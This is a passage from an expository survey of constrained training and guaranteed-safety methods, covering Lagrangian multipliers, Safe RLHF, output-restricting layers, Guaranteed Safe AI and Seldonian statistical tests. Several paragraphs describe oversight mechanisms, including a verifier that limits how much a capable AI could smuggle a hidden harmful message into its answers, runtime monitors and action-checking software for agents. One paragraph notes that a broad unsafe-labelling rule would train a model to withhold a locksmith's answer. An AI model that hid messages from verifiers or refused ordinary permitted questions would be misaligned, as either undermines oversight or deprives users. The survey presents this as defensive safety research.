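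These plain updates fail on the cosine problem. Suppose ε = 0.5 and μ already has its correct value of 0.577. The solution is then at the top of an arch, and gradient descent moves x downhill, away from it. If x drifts too high, the violation raises μ until it pushes x back, but by then μ is too large and x moves too far the other way. Depending on ε, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at 0 or π/2.

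The multiplier responds late because it is a running total of past violations. Ramirez and colleagues damp the swings with a PI (proportional–integral) controller, a device from control engineering that adds a term for the current violation:

μ = max(0, running total + κg(x)).

The multiplier now jumps as soon as x crosses the limit. With small steps, the swings die out if κ is above about 1.5 for ε = 0.5, or above about 4.6 for ε = 0.8. Ramirez and colleagues used κ = 12, and the method found arcsin ε for all eight values of ε they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8. In *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) Is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien prove that damped updates are equivalent to an older technique that adds a squared penalty on violations to the Lagrangian. In the cosine problem, a large enough squared penalty changes the solution from a local maximum of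 the Lagrangian in x to a local minimum.

Damping adds another setting to choose, and instability has been an obstacle. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, describe earlier work on outlining objects in images and estimating human poses, in which simple quadratic penalties on violations gave better results than Lagrangian training. They attribute this partly to multipliers, because a multiplier can stay positive after the network has met a constraint, so training keeps acting on that constraint when it should stop. They also criticize penalties, because when two requirements compete, the penalty for one vanishes as soon as the network meets it, and the next update, aimed at the second, can violate the first again.

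Ramirez and colleagues accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, especially when each step uses only a small batch of data. They reply that a weighted sum has the same noise and non-convexity, and moves the difficulty into choosing the coefficient. This is a fair defense of the Lagrangian method against weighted sums, but it doesn't address Kervadec and colleagues' examples, where the penalties that did better applied only to violations.

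### How hard the settings are to choose

Ramirez and colleagues compared penalties with explicit constraints on 400 two-dimensional points, split evenly between two classes. They trained a linear classifier and required its average predicted probability of class 0 to be at least 70%. Without the requirement, the average is 50% and the accuracy is 99.75%, so meeting it must lower accuracy somewhat. They tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, first as fixed penalty coefficients and then as dual step sizes for the constraint. Six of these values illustrate the pattern.

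| Value tried | Average probability, as fixed coefficient | Accuracy | Average probability, as dual step size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 59.6% | 96.25% |
| 0.01 | 50.0% | 99.75% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 1 | 54.2% | 99.50% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 2.15 | 75.0% | 74.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 4.6 | 88.9% | 50.25% | 70.0% | 84.25% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 50.00% | 70.0% | 84.25% |

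None of the 20 penalty coefficients produced a result within a percentage point of the target, but 15 of the 20 multiplier step sizes did. The other five step sizes, one of which was zero, were too small. At a step size of 0.0001, a shortfall of 20 percentage points throughout all 10,000 updates would raise the multiplier to only 0.2, and the successful runs needed about 1.83.

That value lies between 1 and 2.15, which are adjacent on the grid, and Ramirez and colleagues note that a finer search may well find a coefficient there that works. The experiment therefore shows that a step size is much easier to choose than a penalty coefficient, but not that this problem resembles the cosine example. Part of the gap between 84% and 74% accuracy also arose because the penalised model exceeded the requirement, reaching 75%.

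Their other experiment repeats one by Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022), in *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*. The aim is to save memory by training a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most half of its weights active. A coefficient of 0.001 left 84.5% of the weights active and a coefficient of 1 left 25.3%. Five more runs, each splitting the remaining range of coefficients, gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%, the last of which was within their one-point tolerance. The search took seven complete training runs, whereas Gallego-Posada and colleagues had solved the same kind of problem in one run with a constraint.

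The search took time, but the networks that overshot lost no measurable accuracy on the training data. Training accuracy was between 99.96% and 100% in all seven runs. A designer who only needed to stay under 50% could have stopped at the run with a coefficient of 1.

The Lagrangian method adds little training time per run. The median rose from 5.40 to 5.68 seconds (5.2%) on the probability task and from 8.17 to 8.30 minutes (1.6%) on the sparsity task. Designers can also keep their ordinary tools, because *Cooper*, by Gallego, Ramirez and colleagues, provides the multiplier updates as an add-on to PyTorch, a standard deep-learning library. Defenders of penalties can argue that moderate tuning often gives an adequate result, but Ramirez and colleagues reply that an acceptable trade-off may still violate the constraint.

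### Thresholds and accountability

They also object that fixed penalties weaken accountability. Suppose a classifier must have no fairness gap between two groups. A team that trains it with a penalty can gain accuracy by lowering the coefficient, and the change looks like routine tuning. If the team then reports only accuracy, nobody learns how large the gap became. With a constraint, the team has to state a limit on the gap. Raising that limit from 0 to 0.02 openly changes the problem, and anyone with suitable data can check whether the model meets it.

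This is a good argument for stating thresholds but a weaker one about how to train. The sparsity search used penalties, and the researchers still checked every run against a stated target of 50%. A company can also train with a constraint and keep the limit secret. Constrained training does, however, require someone to choose the limit before it begins. Meeting that limit on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it in use, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, although they add that penalties have the same weakness.

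### Helpful and harmless language models

Developers of chatbots face this choice because the most helpful answer to a dangerous question may also be the most harmful. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought explicit constraints into training from human feedback. They asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to mark each response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. Separating the questions raised agreement among the workers to 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, from 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

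Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings. They trained a second network, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels to score harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below. Ideally, every possible response would have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning cannot easily ensure that, so they constrained the average cost instead, with an adjustable margin.

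A constraint on the average is much weaker. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +8 average −0.1, so without a margin a model could meet the constraint while giving a seriously harmful answer one time in ten.

Training alternates between updating the language model and updating the multiplier, as in the general method. Dai and colleagues applied it for three rounds to Alpaca-7B, a small chat model, collecting new human judgements in each round. From the second round, they also added prompts that had provoked harmful answers. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human evaluators found the final model more helpful. The new data and prompts contributed to these changes, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the multiplier.

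They came closer to isolating it by training with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Five of the weights improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still did worse than the adjusted multiplier when GPT-4 compared the responses. As with the 70% target, a weight they did not try might have done as well.

There is some reason to expect that a suitable penalty coefficient exists. Average reward and average cost are both linear in the probabilities a language model assigns to its responses, and the usual KL penalty is convex in them. If training could set those probabilities freely, the problem would be convex and the right fixed coefficient would recover the constrained optimum. Training can't set them freely in a real network, because changing the network's weights for one prompt also affects its responses to others. Even so, finding the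 coefficient is probably a bigger problem for language models than the one in the cosine example.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this convexity. The method finds the multiplier by solving a convex problem in one variable, without changing the language model's weights. In its most successful version, the model generates several responses and the system picks the one with the best combined score for reward and cost. The results approached those of methods that retrain the model.

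### Constrained training in 2025 and 2026

Chittepu and colleagues point out that Safe RLHF offers no guarantee that the trained model meets even the average constraint. Two later papers partly fill this gap. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that two algorithms of this type converge to the best acceptable policy under its assumptions. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proves convergence for the final model, whereas many older results cover only an average over the models produced during training.

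That distinction matters because nobody can usefully average the weights of a large network over a whole training run. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) give this as one of their objections to multipliers in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, and return to a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost exceeds the limit. If rewards run from 0 to R and λ is at least R/v, the best model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most v, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any possible gain in reward. Their theorem also allows rewards as low as −R, for which λ would in fact have to be twice as large. The guarantee applies to the exact optimum, which training may not find. In practice, they chose a moderate λ by trying several values.

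Human reviewers compared the resulting model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They judged its response less harmful on 677 prompts and more harmful on 455, with the rest tied. They also found it more helpful on 602 and less helpful on 503. But Pandit and colleagues had replaced the cost model as well as the multiplier, so the comparison can't show how much the penalty contributed.

The way an algorithm combines rewards and costs can also distort the effect of the multipliers. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) examines this problem in GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models. GRPO generates a group of attempts at the same task, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If the designer adds up rewards and weighted costs before this rescaling, raising one multiplier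 changes the divisor, which changes the effective weight of every other component. Girgis and colleagues instead rescale each component separately and then apply the multipliers.

They tested this on a model that plans routes for a car, requiring 99% of plans to stay within the drivable area. In real scenes, 92.8% did, which was below the requirement but better than the other methods achieved. Fixed weights made the model worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, when 78.9% of its plans stayed within the area. Equal weights gave 62.5% or 66.1%, depending on the order of rescaling, and the better result with hand-tuned weights was 76.5%. A reward that dropped to zero after any serious violation reached only 80.0%, which Girgis and colleagues attribute to the loss of information about how to improve.

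Length is easier to measure than safety, so it makes a cleaner test. In *LACONIC*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reasoning model to solve mathematics problems with an average budget of 2,000 tokens (word-pieces) per answer. They first tried the standard Lagrangian, which penalizes each answer in proportion to its length minus the budget. This rewarded answers for being shorter even when they were already within the budget, and early in training the model collapsed into extremely short, useless output. They then penalized only tokens over the budget, while still adjusting the multiplier according to average length.

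Across four mathematics benchmarks, the average answer length fell from 5,176 tokens to 2,462, and accuracy fell from 51.06% to 50.28%. In separate runs with a budget of 1,500, a tenfold change in the dual step size made little difference to the final reward. The benchmark answers still averaged more than 2,000 tokens because training had enforced the budget on a different set of problems.

### Both methods need a measure

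Most requirements are harder to turn into a function g than the token count in Liu and colleagues' work, and both methods depend on someone doing it well. Gradient training also requires g to change smoothly with the model's weights. In the 70% experiment, Ramirez and colleagues borrowed a task whose original requirement concerned the share of points that the classifier assigns to class 0. They replaced this share with the average predicted probability of class 0, which has a usable gradient. The two can differ widely. For example, if a classifier gives every point a 70% probability of belonging to class 0, the average is 70%, but the classifier assigns all of the points to that class.

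For harmlessness, g is itself a trained network, and it can be badly wrong. Pandit and colleagues ran Safe RLHF's cost model on 1,000 of Safe RLHF's own responses. It classed 94 as safe, while human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were. It scored one refusal to help extract information from government databases as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contained the words "dangerous" and "unethical". With a cost model like this, the multiplier can keep rising even while the model's answers are harmless.

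Pandit and colleagues blame rankings. Five responses to a prompt yield ten pairwise comparisons but only five safety labels, and when both responses in a pair are safe, the comparison still raises the cost of the less safe one. They therefore trained their cost model on labels alone. But Dai and colleagues had found a plain safety classifier much less effective than their cost model at reducing harm, so the two papers give conflicting evidence on how to build g. Even with an accurate g, a model can score well without behaving well.

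Someone also has to decide which responses to label unsafe. Pandit and colleagues applied the label to any response containing anything that could assist wrongdoing, whatever the user's apparent intent. Under that rule, a correct answer to a locksmith's question about picking a lock is unsafe, and either training method would teach the model to withhold it.

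## Restricting which models can be learned at all

Penalties and multipliers leave unacceptable models in the feasible set Θ and rely on training to avoid them. A designer can sometimes remove those models by choosing a form of model that cannot break the rule. Suppose a model computes an insulin dose in units as 10σ(z), where z is any number and σ is the logistic function. The dose will always be between 0 and 10 units, even if training goes badly, the records contain errors or the patients are unlike any seen before.

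Building a constraint into a model's architecture gives a guarantee that no statistical method can offer. The guarantee needs no coefficient or confidence level, and it holds from the first step of training. Ramirez and colleagues, who favour multipliers, accept that special architectures can enforce a constraint in this way, but argue that modern deep learning often lacks the mathematical structure these architectures need.

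### Building in a rule

A lender may want a credit score that never falls when an applicant's income rises. If the score is a weighted sum, the weight on income has to be zero or more. A neural network meets the same requirement if all its weights are non-negative and no unit's output falls when its input rises, because a chain of non-decreasing steps is non-decreasing. The designer can write each weight as w = eᵛ, which is positive for every v, and use ordinary gradient descent to learn v.

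Requiring non-negative weights can exclude more than the lender intended. Many networks use ReLU units, which output max(0, z), and with non-negative weights these networks can only produce curves that are straight or bend upwards. They cannot learn that an extra £1,000 a year matters less for a rich applicant than for a poor one, even though extra income would never lower anyone's score under that pattern.

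Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, avoid this problem by leaving the network alone and adding a final layer that moves any forbidden output to an allowed one. For a rule of the form a·y ≤ b, where y is the network's output, the layer returns

y − a · max(0, a·y − b) / ‖a‖².

In one of their examples, the first of two outputs must be at least x times the second, where x is the input, so a = (−1, x) and b = 0. For x = 1, suppose the network produces (3, 5). Then a·y = 2 and ‖a‖² = 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4), the nearest allowed point. It would leave an output of (6, 5) unchanged.

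The layer can also handle several rules, up to one pair of upper and lower limits per output, provided the rules are compatible and none of them is redundant. It shifts the output parallel to the limits that the output already meets, so repairing one violation doesn't cause another. The layer has a usable gradient, so the network trains with it in place. Min and Azizan prove that if ordinary networks can approximate a function that obeys the rules, networks with the extra layer can too. With a single rule, this is because the target is an allowed point, and moving the output to the nearest allowed point never takes it further from the target.

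The layer was tested on a curve that had to avoid certain regions. The networks were trained on 50 points with inputs between −1.2 and 1.2, then tested on inputs from −2 to 2. An ordinary network had a mean squared error of 1.85, and one trained with a penalty on violations did worse, at 2.36. With the extra layer, the error was 0.16 and there were no violations. The penalty acted only at the training points, whereas the layer also acted beyond them, where it added correct information about the curve.

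Enforcing a rule can also worsen performance. In a simulation of a vehicle steering round two obstacles, the penalised network had an average cost of 480 but broke the safety limits. The network with the extra layer never broke them and had a cost of 519. A conventional controller also kept to the limits, at a cost of 948. It started from a controller designed without considering the obstacles, and replaced each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. Its cost must be higher partly because it was not trained.

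In reinforcement learning, a filter of this kind is called a shield. The trained policy proposes an action, and the shield allows it or replaces it with an action from a backup policy. The user receives the policy and the shield together, so Θ contains only shielded policies. Min and Azizan argue that shields often reduce performance because the policy usually cannot learn through them.

A shield has to act while a violation can still be avoided. Suppose a car is heading towards a wall at 20 metres per second and can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2a = 400/16 = 25 metres. A shield that only forbids driving into the wall would step in too late, so it must start braking at least 25 metres from the wall. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, the stopping distance is 100 metres, and the shield fails unless its designer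 has allowed for ice.

Finally, a designer can restrict Θ to models that people can read. A decision tree with at most three yes/no questions per patient has at most eight endpoints, and a doctor can check that none of them recommends more than 10 units. A limit on size makes bad models easy to find but, unlike a cap, doesn't exclude them. Researchers sometimes get a readable model from an unreadable one. The speaker in *Provably Safe AI* describes what he calls a toy example, in which an automated method turned a network trained to add numbers into Python code. The researchers then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

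### Rules about outputs and rules about populations

"The dose never exceeds 10 units" is a pointwise requirement, meaning that it applies to each input separately. The lender's rule compares the outputs for two inputs. Anyone who knows the model can in principle check whether either rule holds, without knowing how common any input is.

"The average error is the same in both groups" is a population requirement, so the same model can meet it in one place and fail it in another. Suppose a credit score predicts the chance of repayment from income alone. The score is 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% for four income bands, from lowest to highest, so a higher income never lowers it. Two towns use this score, and in each town groups A and B are the same size and have the same incomes.

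The built-in guarantee holds in both towns. In the first, both groups repay exactly as often as the score predicts, so there is no gap. In the second, members of A repay 5 percentage points more often than predicted in every band and members of B repay 5 points less often, perhaps because A's families have more savings to fall back on. The score is still right on average for each income, but the gap between its errors for the two groups is 10 points.

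Changing the weights would not help in the second town. The groups have the same incomes, so any score based only on income gives them the same average prediction, but their average repayment rates differ by 10 points. Every such model therefore has the same gap, monotone or not.

In the hiring example too, a line of any slope has a large gap in some population, so a feasible set that had to be fair in every possible population would contain no lines. The employer therefore needs to know something about the population to rely on restricting Θ to lines of slope 1, and the guarantee may fail if that knowledge is wrong.

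A few population requirements have solutions that work for every population. For example, a lender who must approve equal shares of both groups can approve everybody. Such solutions tend to be useless because they achieve equality by ignoring information about the applicants.

### Why a language model's architecture excludes no text

A language model writes one token (a word-piece) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

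pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax constrains a model by construction, since its probabilities are always positive and add up to one. No token can therefore have a probability of zero. The exponential of any finite number is positive, so only a score of minus infinity would give zero, and a network with finite weights doesn't produce one.

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 5, 0 and −5, their probabilities are about 99.3%, 0.67% and 0.0045%. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the scores stayed the same, a text of ten copies of the least likely token would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is still positive. The same reasoning applies to any finite text and any vocabulary, so after every prompt, every model in Θ gives a positive probability to any sentence a developer wants to forbid.

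The same property affects training. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, note that the usual softmax loss never reaches exactly zero, even when every prediction is correct. For the loss to approach zero, the weights must grow without limit.

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁴ is no practical danger by itself, and the systems that run language models can reduce it to zero. Some sampling rules discard all but the most likely tokens, and a developer can set the scores of banned tokens to minus infinity after the network has computed them. This kind of filtering is a shield for text, and it works well for rules about form, such as requiring an answer to be "yes" or "no".

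Building a rule into a model's architecture works badly when the rule is about meaning. A recipe for poison can be worded in countless ways and in many languages, and a sentence that is harmless in a novel may be dangerous as an answer to a particular question, so nobody can write down the set of strings to ban. Developers can only try to make harmful answers rare. If one answer in a million is harmful, a service that gives a billion answers a day gives about a thousand harmful ones. The architecture cannot enforce a limit on this rate, because the rate depends on what people ask.

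An AI system's actions are easier to restrict than its words when the actions come from a fixed list, such as "read file" or "send payment". *Containment Verification* (2026) describes software that checks every action an AI agent takes against formal rules, and a proof that the check works. The guarantee holds only if every external effect passes through the check. It does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, because those depend on what the agent's words mean.

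### Excluding solutions or preferring some of them

In machine learning more widely, opinion has moved away from restricting Θ. Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that hard restrictions are unnecessary and probably undesirable. He recommends combining a very flexible set of models with a preference for simple ones.

The traditional advice for fitting a curve to data is to use a low-degree polynomial, such as a quadratic, so that the curve does not fit the noise. In one example, Wilson instead uses a polynomial of degree 15 with a penalty that gets steeper for higher powers of x. If the data lie on a straight line, the curve that fits them with the lowest penalty is a straight line, and higher powers are used only when the data cannot be fitted well without them. In three problems with varying amounts of data, this curve did at least as well as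 both a quadratic and an unpenalised polynomial of degree 15.

He also gives a theorem that explains why a huge Θ need not lead to overfitting. Before seeing the data, assign each model θ a weight P(θ), with the weights adding up to at most 1. For errors between 0 and 1 and n independent training examples, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

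The number of models in Θ does not appear in the formula. With n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the true error of a model with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ is at most 0.06 above its training error, and for a model with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ the margin is 0.19. A model that fits the data and had a high weight from the start can therefore be trusted, however many strange models Θ also contains.

Experiments support this. Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks of increasing size to recognise handwritten digits. A layer of 32 hidden units was enough to fit the training data perfectly, yet larger networks made fewer errors on new digits. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) argue in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that when large networks learn language, the limits of the hypothesis space matter less than the soft preferences within it. Many linguists had expected a learner to need strict limits on the grammars it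 could consider. Critics reply that every learner has a fixed hypothesis space, which Futrell and Mahowald accept but consider trivial.

Soft preferences can even replace a hard rule. Rotating a molecule doesn't change its chemistry, and Wilson describes a network with only a soft preference for predictions that stay the same under rotation. It performed as well as a network restricted to such predictions, and after a little data, rotation had almost no effect on its predictions. Where a symmetry held only approximately, the network with the soft preference did much better than the restricted one.

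Wilson's argument is about accuracy and applies only partly to safety. The error in the theorem could be the share of patients who receive more than 10 units, rather than a prediction error, and the theorem would then limit that share. But the limit applies to an average over patients like those in the training data, with a margin of several percentage points in the examples above. Capping the output at 10 units reduces the share to zero for any group of patients.

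Data that conflict with a preference can override it, which makes preferences good for accuracy but unsuitable for strict rules. This helps if the molecules turn out not to be quite symmetrical. But if the training records include careless doctors who prescribed 12 units, a model with only a preference for 10 or less may learn to prescribe 12. Wilson objects to restrictions that encode a guess about the world, whereas a dose cap encodes a decision about what the model may do. Min and Azizan's networks can enforce a strict rule while remaining fully flexible within it.

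In his paper, he does warn that an architecture can fail to enforce the symmetry it was designed for. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, are supposed to respond to an object in the same way wherever it appears, but coarse sampling inside the network breaks this symmetry. Vision transformers, whose design does not enforce the symmetry, can follow it more closely after training. An architecture's guarantee therefore applies to a running program only if the program matches the mathematical design it is based on.

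### Guaranteed safe AI

Limiting a model's outputs doesn't guarantee safe outcomes. A cap on insulin doses, for example, doesn't ensure that a patient's blood sugar stays at a safe level, because a permitted dose of eight units may be too much for someone who has skipped lunch. To rule out a bad outcome, a designer needs to know what each output will cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building that knowledge into the system. The proposal is the most ambitious attempt so far to allow only models that comply with the designer's constraints.

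Their proposal has three components. A world model describes mathematically what would happen after each output. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The car's shield has simple versions of all three. Its world model is the formula v²/2a, its specification is "never hit the wall", and its verifier compares the stopping distance with the distance left.

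The AI itself can stay as opaque as any large network, because the verifier may check its individual outputs. Finding a proof may be very hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and people only need to understand that program, not the proofs. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the proposal, describes a stricter check for a capable AI that might hide a harmful message in an otherwise acceptable answer. If the verifier also requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can either give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit of its own choosing.

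Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by the safety it would provide. For world models, the lowest grade is having none, black-box simulators rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still. The top grade is for specifications that hold in every possible world and so need no world model. The dose cap is such a specification, but a requirement of equal errors across groups cannot be. Specifications themselves range from the impressions of human judges to a complete account of what people want. Even a modest specification is difficult to write for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it.

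### Whether anyone can build the world model

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that the proofs will always be about the model, never the world. Engineers proved that the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars was free of certain bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one estimate, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, and the proof did not address the other 80%.

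Dickson thinks biology is far harder. Dalrymple and colleagues hope for machines that provably cannot make dangerous DNA. Dickson says that predicting what an unknown virus does to a person would require simulating years of interaction between the virus and the body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell, and a human body has some 36 trillion cells. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says the idea would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

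Defenders answer that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it allows for everything that could really happen. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and it may also allow for things that couldn't happen. For example, a model that only gives 50 degrees as an upper limit on a temperature is imprecise, but if the limit is correct, it can support a proof. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins could help it through the outer membrane of a human cell. This would be much less work than simulating a body, but it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would still miss DNA that does harm by another route, such as the direct insertion into human cells that Dickson mentions.

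The car shows both the appeal and the drawback of this answer. A designer who doesn't know the state of the road can assume that the car slows by anything from 2 to 8 metres per second every second, and brake 100 metres from the wall. The guarantee then holds on both ice and dry tarmac, but on dry tarmac the car brakes four times as far from the wall as it needs to. If the wall is replaced with pedestrians who might do anything, the only provably safe speed is zero. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* calls the claim that useful overapproximations are feasible "risible", and another asks how anyone would produce one for human psychology.

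Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out elaborate, dangerous plans would need accurate models of the world, so such models must be possible. This seems too quick, because an AI needs to find only one plan that works to do harm, while the verifier has to cover every possible plan to prove safety. The AI's own model may also be unreadable.

Defenders argue more convincingly that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. The model can also include a probability that it is wrong. If that probability is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.0001, this is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. Guarantees over many steps therefore need either an extremely good model or frequent checks. Defenders propose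 a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and hands control to a simple backup system when the two differ.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the approach for power grids and supply chains, which people understand well, but concedes that it is not promising for chatbots.

### From physical systems to software

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it to show that AI could control physical systems, such as energy grids, under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers.

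General-purpose AI improved faster than he had expected. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that he came to think ordinary models would soon have the skills the programme had planned to train into specialised ones. ARIA cancelled that part of the programme in November 2025 and moved its £18 million to tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the second round of projects on physical systems too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that risky, dual-use AI might not become openly available.

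Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. A funding call that closed in July 2026 invited some teams to build and verify security-critical software and others to attack it.

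In an earlier US military programme, attackers failed to break verified software components on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The obstacle to verifying more software was the labour of writing proofs, which grew steeply with the size of the software. AI is well suited to reducing that labour.

The new focus also avoids much of Dickson's objection, because most of the world model for software already exists. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) pointed out that ordinary software runs on a machine whose behaviour its designers know, while an AI system acts in surroundings they only partly know. Even so, Dalrymple and colleagues report that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs had left out.

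## Testing a trained model before releasing it

Proving that a system is safe requires a model of the world, which for most problems nobody can supply. A statistical test requires only a sample of the cases the system will meet, and Thomas and colleagues base their alternative to standard machine learning on such tests. They call a learning algorithm Seldonian if, for whatever behaviour measure g and error rate δ the user chooses,

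Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

As before, a(D) is the trained model. The name "Seldonian" comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* who works with probabilities, whereas Asimov's laws of robotics required certainty.

The algorithm's designer has to make the inequality hold without knowing how the data are distributed or which g the user will pick from the class the algorithm supports. Finding the best algorithm that does this is usually infeasible, so a Seldonian algorithm only has to satisfy the inequality and search for a solution that scores well on the main objective.

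Thomas and colleagues let every Seldonian algorithm answer "No Solution Found" instead of returning a model, and they define this answer as acceptable. Otherwise, an algorithm would have no acceptable answer when there are too few data or the user asks for something impossible. An algorithm that always answered "No Solution Found" would therefore satisfy the safety requirement, but a good one gives this answer as rarely as the data permit.

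### How the safety test works

Their regression algorithm puts 20% of the records into a training set and holds out the other 80%. It then uses the training set to choose a single candidate, the most accurate model that it predicts will pass a later test. In most of their regression experiments, it doubles the expected margin of error in this prediction, because an optimistic prediction would often lead to a failed test. Finally, it tests the candidate by computing an upper confidence bound on g from the held-out records. It returns the candidate if the bound is zero or below, and "No Solution Found" otherwise.

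The held-out records must not be used to choose the candidate, because a model tends to look better than it is on the data used to select it. Testing only one candidate also gives a bad model only one chance to pass by luck.

Thomas and colleagues use two formulas for the bound. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent measurements that all lie in a known range of width b. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average is at most

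sample average + b√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

This holds for every distribution within the range, including the worst one, which makes the margin wide. Student's t-test replaces the range with the spread in the sample:

sample average + t · s/√n,

where s is the sample standard deviation and t is a number from a standard table, about 1.64 for δ = 5% and a large sample.

The second formula is exact only if the sample average follows a normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, the average of a large sample usually comes close, but how large the sample must be depends on the data. Suppose a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the user will tolerate one in 2,000, and the held-out set contains 500 patients. There is a 61% chance that none of the 500 suffers harm. The sample average and standard deviation are then both zero, so the bound is zero and the treatment passes. The test therefore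 has a 61% error rate, although the user asked for 5%.

A test using Hoeffding's inequality would avoid this mistake, since its margin for 500 patients is about 5.5 percentage points. For a harm that either happens or doesn't, the binomial distribution gives an exact bound that is much tighter. If no patients were harmed, the treatment would pass after about 6,000 patients with the binomial bound, compared with about six million with Hoeffding's inequality.

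Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on the t-test or similar approximations quasi-Seldonian. They defend these algorithms by arguing that medical researchers accept the same approximations, and they ask designers to state any false assumptions the algorithms rely on.

### How many people a test requires

Suppose an employer wants to confirm that the average prediction error differs by at most 0.1 between two groups, with δ = 0.05. The errors have a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the held-out set contains n people per group. The measured gap then has a standard error of √(2/n). Because the gap could be too large in either direction, the algorithm runs two tests and allows each an error rate of 2.5%, which raises the multiplier to 1.96. The candidate passes if

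|measured gap| + 1.96√(2/n) ≤ 0.1.

With 250 people per group, the margin alone is 0.175, so no candidate can pass, even with a measured gap of zero. The margin falls to 0.1 at about 770 people per group.

That is the minimum for any candidate to pass. Even a perfectly fair line would almost never pass with 770, because its measured gap would have to be almost exactly zero. It has an even chance of passing with about 1,400 people per group and a 90% chance with about 2,600. Tightening the tolerance requires far more data than increasing the confidence. Halving the tolerance to 0.05 quadruples the minimum to about 3,070, while cutting δ from 5% to 1% raises it only to about 1,330.

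Hoeffding's inequality requires a much larger sample. If every prediction error lies between −3 and 3, the difference between two people's errors lies between −6 and 6, a range of width 12, and the minimum is about 26,600 people per group.

Thomas and colleagues found a similar ratio when they applied both versions to the hiring problem with the same tolerance and δ. The version with Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a line more than half the time, and the t-test version needed about 10,000. Neither exceeded the permitted 5% failure rate, and the Hoeffding version returned no unfair lines in 200 trials at each sample size. The fairness requirement gave both a higher squared error than ordinary least squares. Regression with a fixed penalty always returned a line, but with small samples that line was often unfair.

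### Predicting students' grades

Thomas and colleagues tested their method on the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to use scores from nine entrance exams to predict each student's grade average over the first three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4. They required the mean prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

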